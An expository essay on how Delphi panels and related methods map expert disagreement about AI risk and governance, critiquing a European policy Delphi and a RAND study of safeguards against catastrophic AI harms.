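# Mapping expert disagreement about AI risk and AI governance: Delphi panels, persuasion tournaments and adversarial collaborations

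## What it means to map a disagreement

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous artificial intelligence is and what governments should do about it. Some give a negligible probability to AI causing human extinction and others a large one, and people who give similar probabilities can still want opposite laws. Researchers usually report such opinion by surveying a group and publishing an aggregate, such as the mean or median answer. Mapping a disagreement takes more work, because the organisers record people's positions and reasons and try to find the questions on which their reasoning divides. It is an open question whether mapping identifies what experts disagree about better than averaging their probabilities does. Most of the methods are older than the present debate over AI, and the one that AI researchers have borrowed most directly, the Delphi survey, began as a way of producing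 a group judgement.

### The Delphi procedure

In a Delphi, a small team writes a questionnaire and sends it to a panel, whose members answer separately and anonymously. The team summarises the answers, commonly as a median and two quartiles (the values that bound the middle half), and returns the summary with the questions. It may add the members' rationales, their written reasons for a rating or forecast. Each member then keeps or revises their answer, and the cycle repeats. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it.

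Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the repeated rounds with feedback in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave the purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". RAND's methodological guidance still describes the method as a way to develop group consensus, which researchers use as evidence.

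*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains each part of the procedure as a remedy for a problem with meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of people who dominate a group by talking the most, since how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback removes discussion that serves personal and group interests but doesn't help solve the problem. Defining the group's answer statistically reduces the pressure to conform, because members don't have to agree and the median still reflects everyone's view.

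Dalkey also argued for using the median because it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. A decision-maker who cannot tell the better experts from the worse ones therefore does at least as well with the median as with an expert picked at random. Dalkey saw a major advantage in replacing the panel's diverse opinions with a single representative one, though he left open in a footnote whether decision-makers should look at the full distribution instead.

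His team tested the procedure in 1968 on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, using almanac questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The first answers varied widely. After feedback they converged, and the group median became more accurate more often than not, although the gain was small. When the team asked again without giving feedback, accuracy did not improve. In one comparison with face-to-face discussion, the questionnaire group was more accurate on 13 of 20 questions and the discussion group on 7, a difference too small to be statistically significant by itself.

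RAND later published Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Dalkey's evidence is more favourable but hard to apply to AI, because his team could check answers against known figures, such as the number of telephones, whereas nobody can look up the probability of an AI catastrophe. When a panel's answers to that question converge, one cannot tell from the numbers alone whether members learned from each other or merely deferred to the group's middle estimate.

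### Turoff's policy Delphi

Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969, published an account of it in 1970, and explained the reasoning again in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975). He defined a policy issue as one that has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". An analyst can estimate what one option would achieve, but if that estimate settled the matter for everyone concerned, it would no longer be a policy issue. In his account, the decision-maker wants the panel to present all the options with the evidence for each, rather than make the decision. The organisers therefore look for the strongest opposing views, and may even design the exercise to make consensus unlikely.

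The work has six phases. The panel formulates the issue, lists the options and takes initial positions, which show the organisers where members already agree and disagree. Members then give the assumptions and facts behind their positions, assess one another's reasons, and reconsider the options in light of those assessments. In principle this takes five rounds. Most organisers reduce this to three or four by drafting the obvious options themselves and asking for underlying assumptions in the first questionnaire.

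Turoff thought at least four rating scales were needed. Members rate options for desirability and feasibility, and they rate each supporting argument for importance and confidence, meaning how safely one could rely on the argument. The scales separate judgements that a vote for or against would combine. For example, an option can be desirable but unworkable, and a member can think an argument is false but important because other people believe it. Turoff left out the neutral midpoint because a neutral vote adds little to a policy debate, but he always allowed "no judgment".

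A 1970 Delphi on American civil defence policy is an example of this design. RAND and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, a federal agency, knew beforehand that their respondents disagreed strongly. On some items, respondents had to choose a side by circling "should" or "should not", or "could" or "could not", and develop the strongest arguments on the various sides. The first round had about seventy items. Respondents produced about eight times as much material as they had received.

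Turoff observed that people with strong views tend to assume at first that their opponents have misunderstood the problem and that a few simple comments will correct them. They realise only when the third round comes back that the other side also thinks it has a case, and then they begin to argue carefully. A panel can also start in agreement and end in disagreement because it finds that the issue is less simple than it looked. Turoff thought this could be a useful result, whereas the organiser of a consensus Delphi would probably regard it as a failure. The two methods overlap, however. Helmer had noticed that opinions occasionally split into two groups, and IFTF, the Institute for the Future, quotes him as writing that Delphi could then "help to clarify the issue even in the absence of a group consensus".

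The organisers of a policy Delphi have a good deal of power over its results. They condense the comments, remove duplicates and may add points that the panel has neglected, though Turoff relied on their integrity to add few. He also warned that votes on policy items are very sensitive to wording.

Some Delphi variants have the panel judge arguments instead of estimates. In *Computerized Argument Delphi Technique*, for example, more than 100 contributors criticised one another's arguments about the price of petroleum, and the study modelled those arguments as a graph. A persuasion tournament is a forecasting contest that also rewards participants for reasons that persuade others. A 2022 tournament applied the format to threats to human survival, including AI. An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people on opposing sides agree on what evidence would bear on their dispute.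 A 2023 project brought together people who feared a catastrophe from AI and people who doubted that one would happen.

### What an average hides

Suppose that two panels of twenty people each estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Everyone on the first panel says 5%, while on the second, ten people say 1% and ten say 9%. Both panels have a mean and a median of 5% (taking the median as the midpoint between the two middle answers), yet nobody on the second panel believes 5%. If a costly safeguard is worth buying whenever the risk exceeds 4%, the first panel favours it unanimously and the second splits evenly. Adding one more person who says 1% to the second panel would lower its median from 5% to 1%, but its mean only to about 4.8%.

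An organiser can fix this much without a map by publishing the spread of answers. The spread is also a sign of how far to trust the median, since Dalkey found that a group's average error rose linearly with the dispersion of its first-round answers.

Disagreement can also stay hidden when every answer is published. Suppose Ada and Ben both put the probability of catastrophe at 4%. Each multiplied the chance that somebody builds an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe by the chance that such a system, once built, causes one. The second factor is a conditional forecast, the probability of an event assuming that another event happens. Ada's figures are 40% and 10%, and Ben's are 5% and 80%.

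Now offer them two safeguards. One takes five percentage points off the chance that anybody builds the system. By Ada's reckoning it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 4% to 3.5%, and by Ben's it removes the risk altogether. The other takes five points off the chance that a finished system causes a catastrophe. That lowers Ada's total from 4% to 2% but Ben's only to 3.75%. At equal cost Ada would fund work on making the systems safe and Ben would fund efforts to stop anyone building them. The general rule is that a small reduction in one factor is worth that reduction multiplied by the other factor. (The result does depend on how a safeguard works. One that halved either factor, whatever its size, would be worth two points to both of them, so an organiser has to ask what members expect a safeguard to do as well as how they arrived at 4%.)

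If Ada and Ben learned that somebody had built the system, they would no longer agree. Ada would say 10% and Ben 80%. Whether anybody will build it is therefore a crux, especially for Ben. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main dispute. Cruxes differ between people, because the same answer may reverse one person's view and barely change another's. Some hotly contested questions are not cruxes. For example, two people can argue at length about the year in which AI will match human experts, yet both support the same licensing law whichever of them is right. Turoff's separate ratings for confidence and importance partly capture the difference between a contested question and a crux, since a panel member can be certain of a claim and still think it has little bearing on the policy. More recently, researchers have tried to score cruxes numerically by how much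 they expect the answers to shift people's beliefs.

Averages can still be useful. If the members of a panel are all making noisy estimates of the same quantity, and the decision depends only on that quantity, Dalkey's argument for the median holds and a map of reasons may add little. In Ada and Ben's case, though, the decision depends on quantities that nobody asked them to estimate.

### Five kinds of disagreement

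Suppose one panel member rates a proposal to license the developers of the most capable AI models as very desirable and another rates it as very undesirable. Turoff wanted organisers to find out whether this kind of disagreement comes from uncertainty about the consequences or from a conflict of interests. A finer division is useful for AI, because people may disagree about definitions, present facts, forecasts, values or political feasibility, and evidence helps more with some of these than others. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) give several examples from a policy Delphi on European AI governance that they ran with 29 experts in 2024.

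Disputes over definitions are often the easiest to resolve. If one panelist counts only human extinction as an existential catastrophe and another includes a permanent collapse of civilisation, they may report probabilities of 2% and 6% even if they agree on how likely each outcome is. Data can't settle which meaning is correct, but the organiser can choose one and ask again. Disputes over legal definitions are harder to resolve. One of the European experts thought the definitions in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, were too broad and ambiguous, while others saw their breadth as a sign of flexibility. They disagreed about which systems the law should cover, and an organiser can't resolve that by choosing a definition.

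Evidence helps most with disagreements about present facts. Another expert rejected industry self-regulation, saying that AI companies in the United Kingdom had committed to giving early access to their models for testing but had not done so. Someone with the commitments and the testing records could check that claim. The records may be confidential, or the parties may dispute what counts as early, but the answer already exists, and an organiser can sometimes obtain it between rounds.

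The evidence needed to settle a disagreement about a forecast usually arrives too late. The European panel considered whether governments would severely restrict the development of larger and more capable models "in the next few years". People will eventually be able to check this, provided that somebody first defines "severely" and sets a date, but a policymaker who has to act now can only look for earlier events that would favour one side. Some forecasts never resolve. The same panel's answers ranged from very unlikely to very likely on whether the EU's approach would hinder innovation and drive companies elsewhere. Researchers can count the companies that leave, but they can't tell how many left because of the regulation without knowing what would have happened in its absence, which nobody can observe. Comparisons with other regions can reduce that disagreement but can't fully resolve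 it.

Two people could assign the same probability to every harm from AI and still set different priorities, because one gives more weight to discrimination against people alive now and the other to the survival of future generations. Data cannot settle this disagreement over values. Dalkey considered whether a group might approach a "correct" value judgement. He proposed checking that its answers were neither spread evenly nor clustered at two extremes, that they converged after feedback, and that similar groups reached similar results. He also noted some evidence that personal value judgements hardly converge under feedback. Even if a panel passed all these tests, the reason might only be that its members had similar values to begin with. Argument can change people's values, and a vote or negotiated compromise can produce a decision without changing them. Evidence can show that an apparent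 disagreement over values is really about probabilities. For example, several of the European experts said they worried more about near-term and mid-term harms than about long-term existential risk. This could reflect their values, or they may have thought existential catastrophe very improbable.

Political feasibility concerns what governments could bring about if they tried. In the European panel's first round, 86% of respondents rated robust global AI governance by the end of the decade as desirable or very desirable, but only 28% rated it as likely or very likely. Respondents were rating probability, so the low figure mixes the opinion that governments could not agree on such governance with the opinion that they could but will not make the effort. Turoff's scale measured feasibility directly, and an option earned the top grade, "definitely feasible", only if it faced no political roadblocks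 and was acceptable to the public. Evidence about feasibility includes records of past negotiations, counts of likely votes and governments' stated positions. A successful attempt proves feasibility, but a failed one does not disprove it, because the negotiators may have been clumsy or the timing wrong. Opinions about feasibility can also be self-fulfilling, since governments that believe a treaty is impossible have little reason to start negotiating one.

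## Writing policy statements and reading the agreement scores

As far as Ojanen and colleagues knew, the European panel was the first policy Delphi on the governance of AI itself. They ran it at Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, between April and June 2024 and published the results in December 2025. Most earlier Delphis on AI were about its uses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Alon and colleagues of 13 Delphi studies on AI from 2014 to 2024, on topics including health care, manufacturing and the general capabilities of AI. One panel in those years forecast the role of AI in pathology by 2030, and another assessed possible uses in car manufacturing.

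The closest precedent is *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, by Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023). Their panel rated 52 ways to address the ethical problems of AI, from education campaigns to an international treaty. Ojanen and colleagues call the study too general to connect with concrete policies in particular jurisdictions. This is a little unfair, because the list included impact assessments under the EU's data protection law and a specialist regulator for algorithmic safety.

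The Demos Helsinki team tested its questions at an expert roundtable in Brussels. It then invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, all with a record in digital or AI policy. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second and 12 answered both, so 29 experts took part, about one in seven of those invited. In the first round, the experts rated eight statements about the future for probability and desirability, on five-point scales with a neutral midpoint. They also ranked priorities and picked the most serious risks from a list. In the second round, they rated how important specific policies were or how far they agreed with them. Every rated item had a field for comments, and the experts wrote so much that Ojanen and colleagues could quote only a selection.

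### Wording the statements

The wording of a statement affects what members' answers mean. One first-round statement described robust global AI governance and gave the United Nations as an example of how it might come about, and 86% of the panel thought this governance desirable. In the second round, members rated five forums for global cooperation on AI, and the UN came last, with a mean of 2.79 on a scale where 3 was neutral. Changes in the panel's membership may explain some of the difference, but many people still seem to have endorsed the goal without endorsing the example.

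The result on self-regulation raises a similar difficulty. In all, 80% disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments (checks that a product meets the rules) and codes of practice. A member who trusted technical standards but not voluntary codes could say so in a comment but not through a rating. In the same round, 55% rated standard-setting with industry, listed as a separate item, as somewhat or very important for keeping EU regulation up to date. The panel seems to have objected to leaving regulation to companies rather than to standards themselves.

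From the same set of ratings, Ojanen and colleagues draw their main policy conclusion, that the durability of EU AI regulation depends more on enforcement than on technology neutrality. They asked what would make the regulation "future-proof", meaning able to cope with new technology. Sufficient resources for the authorities that enforce the AI Act came first, with a mean of 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 5; 67% of respondents called them very important and another 17% somewhat important. A technology-neutral definition of AI, one not tied to particular techniques, scored much lower, with a mean of 3.61; 61% thought it important to some degree, and 11% thought it not important at all.

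However, the item asked only about a neutral *definition*. One respondent supported technology-neutral regulation but thought a technology-neutral definition of AI might be "a red herring". Members also rated each option separately, so they could rate enforcement resources very important without giving up anything else. The comments support the emphasis on enforcement, since several members criticised the weak enforcement of EU data protection law, but they give less support to the conclusion that neutrality matters little.

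Ranking questions force members to choose, but these worked badly. In the first round 21 people ranked five priorities for AI governance, with 1 as the most important, and citizen participation came last. Random rankings would have given each option a total of about 63. The actual totals ran from 59 for transparency and fairness to 66 for citizen participation, so last place means very little. Respondents complained that ranking was difficult because they considered many options equally important, and the team dropped the format in the second round. It also discarded another first-round item because some members had treated it as a ranking and used each number once. On that item 5 meant "very important", the reverse of the ranking question's scale, which probably added to the confusion.

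### Wanted but not expected

The double ratings produced the study's best-known finding, which Ojanen and colleagues call the desirability-probability gap. Global governance had a mean desirability of 4.38 and a mean probability of 2.91. For new forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels, the figures were 4.14 and 2.82. By contrast, 81% of the panel thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation, but 86% thought this undesirable or very undesirable.

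Ojanen and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. Democratic lawmaking is slow, and long-term reforms can lose politicians votes before they bring any benefit. Talk of an AI race between countries may also make the more desirable policies look like a way to lose. These explanations are plausible, but the ratings do not test them. The wording of the statements may account for part of the gap, since adding "robust" and a deadline tends to make a statement more attractive but less probable. General pessimism is a weaker explanation, because the panel did not want EU regulation to hinder innovation and drive companies away, yet only 19% thought this likely.

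The gap between desirability and probability is also less clear-cut than the conclusion that the most desirable policies are the least probable. On global governance, 37% of answers were on the unlikely side, 36% were neutral and 28% were on the likely side, which is closer to a three-way split than to a shared expectation of failure. Severe restriction of large AI models had the lowest mean probability of the policies, at 2.68, and its desirability was only 3.33.

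An earlier study by Stahl and colleagues helps to explain such gaps because its panel rated feasibility ("in theory, is it possible to have this measure in place?") separately from desirability and probability in reality. Across all 52 measures, the average ratings were 3.99 for desirability, 3.62 for feasibility and 3.21 for probability. The drop from desirability to feasibility suggests doubt about whether people could put a measure in place, especially for tools that detect synthetic images and text. The further drop to probability suggests doubt about whether they would do so. For example, members thought it much more feasible than probable that "unsmart" products would stay on sale. The Demos Helsinki probability ratings combine both kinds of doubt.

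Stahl and colleagues collected three ratings but averaged them into a single score, and took only the 15 highest-scoring measures into the final round. A measure that members strongly wanted but did not expect could lose to a moderately popular one that already existed. Investigative journalism and the exchange of best practices scored highest. No regulatory measure reached the top 15, and 12 regulatory measures were in the bottom 15, although regulation was the response that members had mentioned most often in the first round. Members then had to choose three measures from the shortlist, so nobody could select legislation. Regulatory measures also had the lowest mean desirability of the three categories, so the averaging was only part of the reason for their low scores.

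The study did not produce the hoped-for consensus. Only 16 of the 43 respondents selected even the most popular measure on the shortlist, systematic methods for testing AI systems. SHERPA, the EU-funded project that commissioned the study, did not follow the panel's views on regulation. Santiago, Stahl and colleagues (2020) explain in *Delphi Study Report* that the project relied on its other research when it recommended a stronger EU regulatory framework and an EU agency for AI.

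### Two consensus rules

A consensus rule is the threshold above which researchers count a spread of answers as agreement. Ojanen and colleagues took theirs from an earlier guide to policy Delphis. For each item, they added the percentages for two adjacent answers and used the pair with the largest total. A total above 80% counted as high consensus, above 70% as medium and above 60% as low. Adding "likely" to "very likely" is reasonable because both answers are on the same side of the scale, but the rule as they applied it also allows pairs that include the neutral midpoint.

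This matters for the statement that safety concerns would soon lead to severe restrictions on large AI models. On probability, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% "neutral", which the study combines and reports as 82%, a high consensus for "neutral to unlikely". But only ten of the 22 respondents, fewer than half, thought restrictions unlikely or very unlikely. Nine were neutral and three thought them likely or very likely. The published percentages leave out one person, whose answer must have been "very likely" to produce the mean in the appendix. A neutral answer is also hard to interpret on a probability scale, since it may mean even odds, uncertainty or no opinion.

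The rule can even produce consensus in opposite directions. When the panel rated the importance of the Data Act, an EU law on access to data, for enforcing the AI Act, 37% were neutral, 26% chose "somewhat unimportant" and 26% chose "somewhat important". The study reports a low consensus of 63% for both "neutral to somewhat unimportant" and "neutral to somewhat important".

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi with 272 experts that was part of the work on MIT's catalogue of AI risks, used a stricter rule. It required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. The statement about restricting large models has a median of 3, or neutral. About 91% of answers lie within one point of it, which meets the first condition, but only 41% lie exactly on it, so the statement fails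 the rule. The same calculation for the study's other main results, using its published percentages, gives the following:

| Item | Adjacent answers combined | Within one point of the median | On the median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI outpaces governments (probability) | 81% | 100% | 45% |
| Large models severely restricted (probability) | 82% | 91% | 41% |
| Robust global governance (desirability) | 86% | 86% | 57% |
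| Reliance on industry self-regulation (agreement) | 80% | 90% | 45% |
| Resources for enforcement (importance) | 84% | 84% | 67% |

Ojanen and colleagues counted all five as high consensus, but none meets both conditions of the stricter rule. Some of these failures are less serious than others. Nobody thought it unlikely that AI would outpace governments, and that item fails only because members divided between "likely" and "very likely", which a policymaker could reasonably treat as agreement. The items on global governance and enforcement have a median of 5, at the end of the scale, so only two answers fall within one point of the median instead of three.

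Saeri and colleagues designed their rule for ratings of who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them. They did not apply it to probabilities of harm, for which they collected full distributions. One of their charts also marks consensus by the 90% condition alone, which the item on restricting models would pass. The case against calling that item a consensus therefore doesn't depend on accepting their exact thresholds. It is enough to report that three members were above the midpoint, nine were on it and ten were below it.

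In small panels, one answer can also change the consensus label. The figure for self-regulation is exactly 80%, but the study defines high consensus as above 80%. The reported percentages fit 20 answers, although the second round had 19 respondents. The mean and standard deviation in the appendix fit 15 of 19 people disagreeing, or 79%. The difference has no practical importance, but it would make the result a medium consensus.

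### What the comments revealed

Neither rule would have revealed the panel's division over existential risk. In the first round, members rated the risks from AI development over the next two decades from 1 (negligible) to 5 (extreme). The mean was 3.95, and the figures in the appendix imply that 13 of the 22 members answered 4 and the other nine answered 3 or 5. With one more answer of 4, the ratings would have met even Saeri and colleagues' rule. In the comments, however, some members worried more about nearer-term harms, while others were concerned about existential safety. Someone who fears that a few companies will dominate politics and someone who fears losing control of an AI system can both answer 4, yet they may want quite different laws.

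Other ratings partly reflected the division. When members chose up to three prominent risks to democratic societies, 12 chose the concentration of power in AI companies and only five chose the safety and security of advanced systems. In the second round, the statement that international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of the most advanced systems received a mean rating of 2.68, with widely spread answers. Members gave reasons for their disagreement in their comments. One thought safety an insufficient perspective because concentrated power was the major risk. Another called the discussion of safety "partly reductive" but also thought it could make international cooperation possible. The first comment is about which harms matter most and the second is about political strategy, so an organiser would need different questions to pursue each.

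The comments are also imperfect evidence because they were optional, the researchers selected the quotations, and the article does not give the number of people on each side of the division. Comments can reveal that a rating combines two concerns, but measuring the division requires another rating. The team could have asked the second-round panel to rate near-term and existential risks separately, but did not.

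### Departures from Delphi practice

Only two people from industry took part in the first round, and only one, who was new, in the second. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. They argue that it matters less for the finding on enforcement, because companies also want legal certainty. That is possible, but a company can want clear rules without wanting a better-funded regulator. The effect on the self-regulation item could be large. If four more industry members had answered, enough to match the five policymakers, and all four had supported self-regulation, the share disagreeing would have fallen from 80% to about two-thirds. They might not all have supported it, but the panel had too few industry members to show what industry thinks.

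Seven of the 19 second-round respondents had not taken part in the first. Conventional Delphis keep the same panel, but Ojanen and colleagues defend the change as a way to bring in more perspectives, which is the purpose of a policy Delphi. They observed no systematic difference between the ratings of new and returning members, though with groups of seven and twelve they could have missed a small or moderate one. The new members do little to weaken the results for individual items, because the second round asked new questions and the study did not measure changes of opinion. Membership also changed in the study by Stahl and colleagues, where 26 people answered the second round and 43 the third. Their ethics approval required anonymous data, so they could not track individuals' answers between rounds.

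The lack of full feedback is more serious. Members of the Demos Helsinki panel received only general findings from the first round, and nobody could revise a rating. *The art in policy Delphi practice* (Vicente Oliva, 2026), a review of 164 policy Delphi studies, treats two rounds as the minimum because the second lets participants review the panel's earlier answers. Ojanen and colleagues attribute their choice to the volume of comments, the second round's focus on specific policies, and their aim of showing a range of options instead of pushing members towards consensus. They add that the new members could not have refined answers they had never given.

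The volume of comments is a constraint for a small team, but summarising them is part of the organisers' work in any Delphi. New members could have read the summary too. The argument about consensus is the weakest, because members can answer each other's reasons, as Turoff wanted, without coming to agree. Without full feedback, the exercise was more like two linked surveys than a Delphi. It collected a wide range of views, including those of people who feared existential catastrophe and people who thought that fear was a distraction, but neither group could respond to the other's arguments.

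## Rating proposed safeguards over several rounds

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND Delphi study in which 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The harms included cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of human control. Unlike the European panel, these experts could reconsider their ratings over three rounds. The study ran online in January and February 2025, and the report came out in March 2026.

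The panel rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards most favourably, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors least favourably. But it was not strongly optimistic that these measures would lead anyone to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and it was unsure whether most of them were desirable or feasible. By the end of the study, members had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

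The measures at the two ends of the ranking need very different amounts of government involvement. A company can set up a disclosure programme on its own, inviting outsiders to report dangerous flaws and paying those who find them. Romanosky and colleagues suggest supporting such programmes with legal safe harbours, which would protect researchers who test models in good faith from lawsuits. A mandatory audit requires a statute, qualified auditors and an auditing standard. Romanosky and colleagues advise decision-makers to concentrate on the more promising categories that do not need the federal government. That advice relies heavily on the feasibility ratings, so it is important to understand why those ratings fell during the study.

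### What a change between rounds can mean

Some first-round disagreements are misunderstandings. Suppose 24 people rate the feasibility of mandatory audits from 1 to 5, and half answer 2 and half answer 4. Their comments show that the first group pictured government inspectors in a company's offices, while the second pictured an accounting firm that the company hires. The organiser splits the item in two and asks again. If nearly everyone now gives the inspectors a 2 and the hired firm a 4, the panel had disagreed only about what "audit" meant.

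If the split persists under the clearer wording, the next round can show each side the other's reasons. A disagreement that survives this probably has some substance, but the evidence is weak because busy people skim comments and some keep their first answer to stay consistent. An organiser can check whether members understand the other side by asking them to write the best argument against their own rating before they rate again. If members do this well and still disagree, it is worth looking for the crux.

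The panel's average is a poor guide to how members' ratings changed. It can stay at 3 while eight people go up a point and eight others go down a point. It can also fall without anybody changing their mind. Suppose sixteen members rate an option 2.5 on average and the other eight rate it 4, which gives a mean of 3. If those eight drop out before the last round, the mean falls to 2.5. Organisers should therefore compare the same people's answers across rounds. Dropout may matter for RAND's study. RAND gives the size of the panel as 24, but ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short secondary summary under the same title, gives 16. The smaller figure could be a mistake, or it could be the number who stayed to the end, in which case departures might explain some of the growing scepticism.

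Members may also change their ratings to fit in. Conformity pulls high and low ratings towards the middle, so the spread narrows while the median stays roughly where it was. Good arguments can have the same effect if they correct errors on both sides, but they can also move the whole panel's median, which is hard to explain as deference to the original median. By this test, RAND's result looks more like persuasion than conformity, because the panel became more pessimistic about most categories. The test isn't decisive, because members could have conformed to the comments instead of the ratings. Comments on feasibility may well be more pessimistic than the ratings, since a person who sees an obstacle has more to write than a person who sees none.

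News could have had the same effect. Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, and The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) recounts that his administration, in its early days, rescinded President Biden's framework for AI governance. Someone who thought a federal audit law unlikely at the start of the year had good reason to think it even less likely by February, whatever the other panelists had written. To separate the effects of news and feedback, an organiser needs a comparison group that answers the same questions on the same dates without seeing anyone else's answers. If that group's ratings fall just as far, feedback probably had little to do with the change.

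A comparison group takes experts away from a panel that may already be too small. The organiser can instead keep everyone on the panel and ask those who change a rating which comment, fact or event prompted the change. People don't always know why they changed their minds, and few will admit to having followed the crowd. Even so, if ten members cite the same argument, the organiser has some evidence that it changed people's ratings, which the ratings alone could not provide.

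### Why the American and European panels differ

The RAND panel put voluntary standards near the top, whereas 80% of the European panel opposed reliance on industry self-regulation. Several other differences between the studies could have produced this contrast, so it doesn't necessarily mean that American experts trust AI companies more than European experts do.

The two panels answered different questions. The European statement was about whether EU policy should *rely* on self-regulation, and it covered all AI policy. RAND's panel considered voluntary standards as one of 11 categories, and only as a way to make catastrophe less likely. Someone could consistently welcome voluntary standards in addition to the law but not in place of it, as some of the Europeans apparently did.

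The RAND panel also considered feasibility, which the European item on self-regulation did not cover. Feasibility can change which measure ranks first. In an invented example, a panel believes that mandatory audits would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20% and voluntary standards would cut it by 3%. The standards have an 80% chance of adoption, so the expected reduction from pursuing them is 2.4%. If the audits have a 15% chance of adoption, their expected reduction is 3% and they rank first. If the members then read one another's comments and lower that chance to 10%, the expected reduction from audits falls to 2% and the standards rank first. Nobody has changed their mind about how well either measure would work, and the same people could still vote against relying on self-regulation, as the Europeans did.

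RAND describes the desirability of most categories as uncertain. If so, feasibility explains only part of its ranking, and the American panel was probably less enthusiastic about strict regulation than the European one. According to ThinkTankWeekly, however, the experts rated nearly all the categories as desirable and doubted only whether they were feasible in the current political environment, in which case feasibility could explain almost the whole ranking. RAND's account deserves more weight because it describes its own study.

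Feasibility also depends on the country. The EU adopted the AI Act in the spring of 2024, while the European panel was at work, so the panelists could take the law as given and ask for money to enforce it. In the United States, Congress would first have had to pass such a law. An American and a European who agreed completely about the value of audits could therefore both be right to rate their feasibility very differently.

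Timing may have contributed, since one panel answered before a change of government in Washington and the other after it. European policy has also shifted. Ojanen and colleagues note that in 2025 the European Commission proposed deregulatory measures in response to geopolitical competition. A European panel that met after that proposal might have been less hopeful about enforcement, but the proposal would not have given it a reason to trust self-regulation.

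Chance is a poor explanation for the European result. If experts in general were evenly divided over self-regulation, a random group of 19 would include 15 or more opponents only about 1% of the time. But the panel wasn't random, and its shortage of industry members could account for much of the difference. Comparing people with similar jobs across the two panels would help test this.

Wording and feasibility seem to me the likeliest explanations, because each could produce the contrast without any difference in what the experts believe about companies. An organiser who wanted to test this could put the same proposal to panels in both places, with a fixed description, and ask four questions about it:

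- How much would this measure reduce the probability of a catastrophe if it were in force?
- Would you support it?
- How probable is it that your government will adopt it within five years?
- How would that probability change after a serious accident involving AI?

If the panels answered the first two questions similarly but the third differently, they would disagree about politics rather than safeguards.

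### What US governments have adopted since

The RAND panel's forecast about the federal government has held up so far, although most of its five-to-ten-year period remains. The main federal steps since then have been voluntary for companies. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes an executive order under which developers voluntarily give the government access to advanced models before release. In autumn 2026, AI executives met at the White House and agreed to new internal controls, independent outside audits and broader board oversight. The agreement is also voluntary, though the Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) welcomes it as a useful start.

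The states have gone further. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The total is a poor measure of what states will do about catastrophic risk, because the bills cover subjects as varied as deepfakes, biased decision-making and rogue AI systems. The two laws closest to the panel's subject are California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which followed in December and takes effect in January 2027. An opinion piece in The Progressive lists their main elements as annual safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and penalties for companies that do not comply, though it mistakenly calls both laws proposals. California also requires companies to report AI catastrophes within fifteen days.

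The panel's forecast was about comprehensive federal action, so these state laws do not contradict it. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that progress may depend on states and on voluntary measures. But the state laws may not last, because in March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws.

Later events also show a difficulty with RAND's categories. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework but lets them write most of it themselves, which combines a legal duty with standards the company chooses. The White House agreement includes voluntary outside audits, which the panel thought more promising than the mandatory audits it ranked near the bottom. If an organiser asks separately about the type of safeguard and how compulsory it should be, the panel's answers can still be useful when governments combine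 the two in unexpected ways.

Adoption tests only whether a measure was feasible. Nobody yet knows whether these laws and promises have made a catastrophe less probable. Feasibility can also change. TechTarget links the executive order to alarm over reports that Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed. RAND's panel gave its last answers before any of this happened, thirteen months before the study came out, and both California and New York had acted by the time it was published. Anyone who uses a Delphi on policy should check the date of the last round as well as the publication date.

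### Keeping the questionnaire open

A real-time Delphi avoids some of this delay by having no rounds. The questionnaire stays open online, and members can return at any time to see others' contributions and change their own answers. A large example is *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), from the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. The network defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems about as well as humans or better. It first put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts, then used their answers to draft a questionnaire for a much broader panel.

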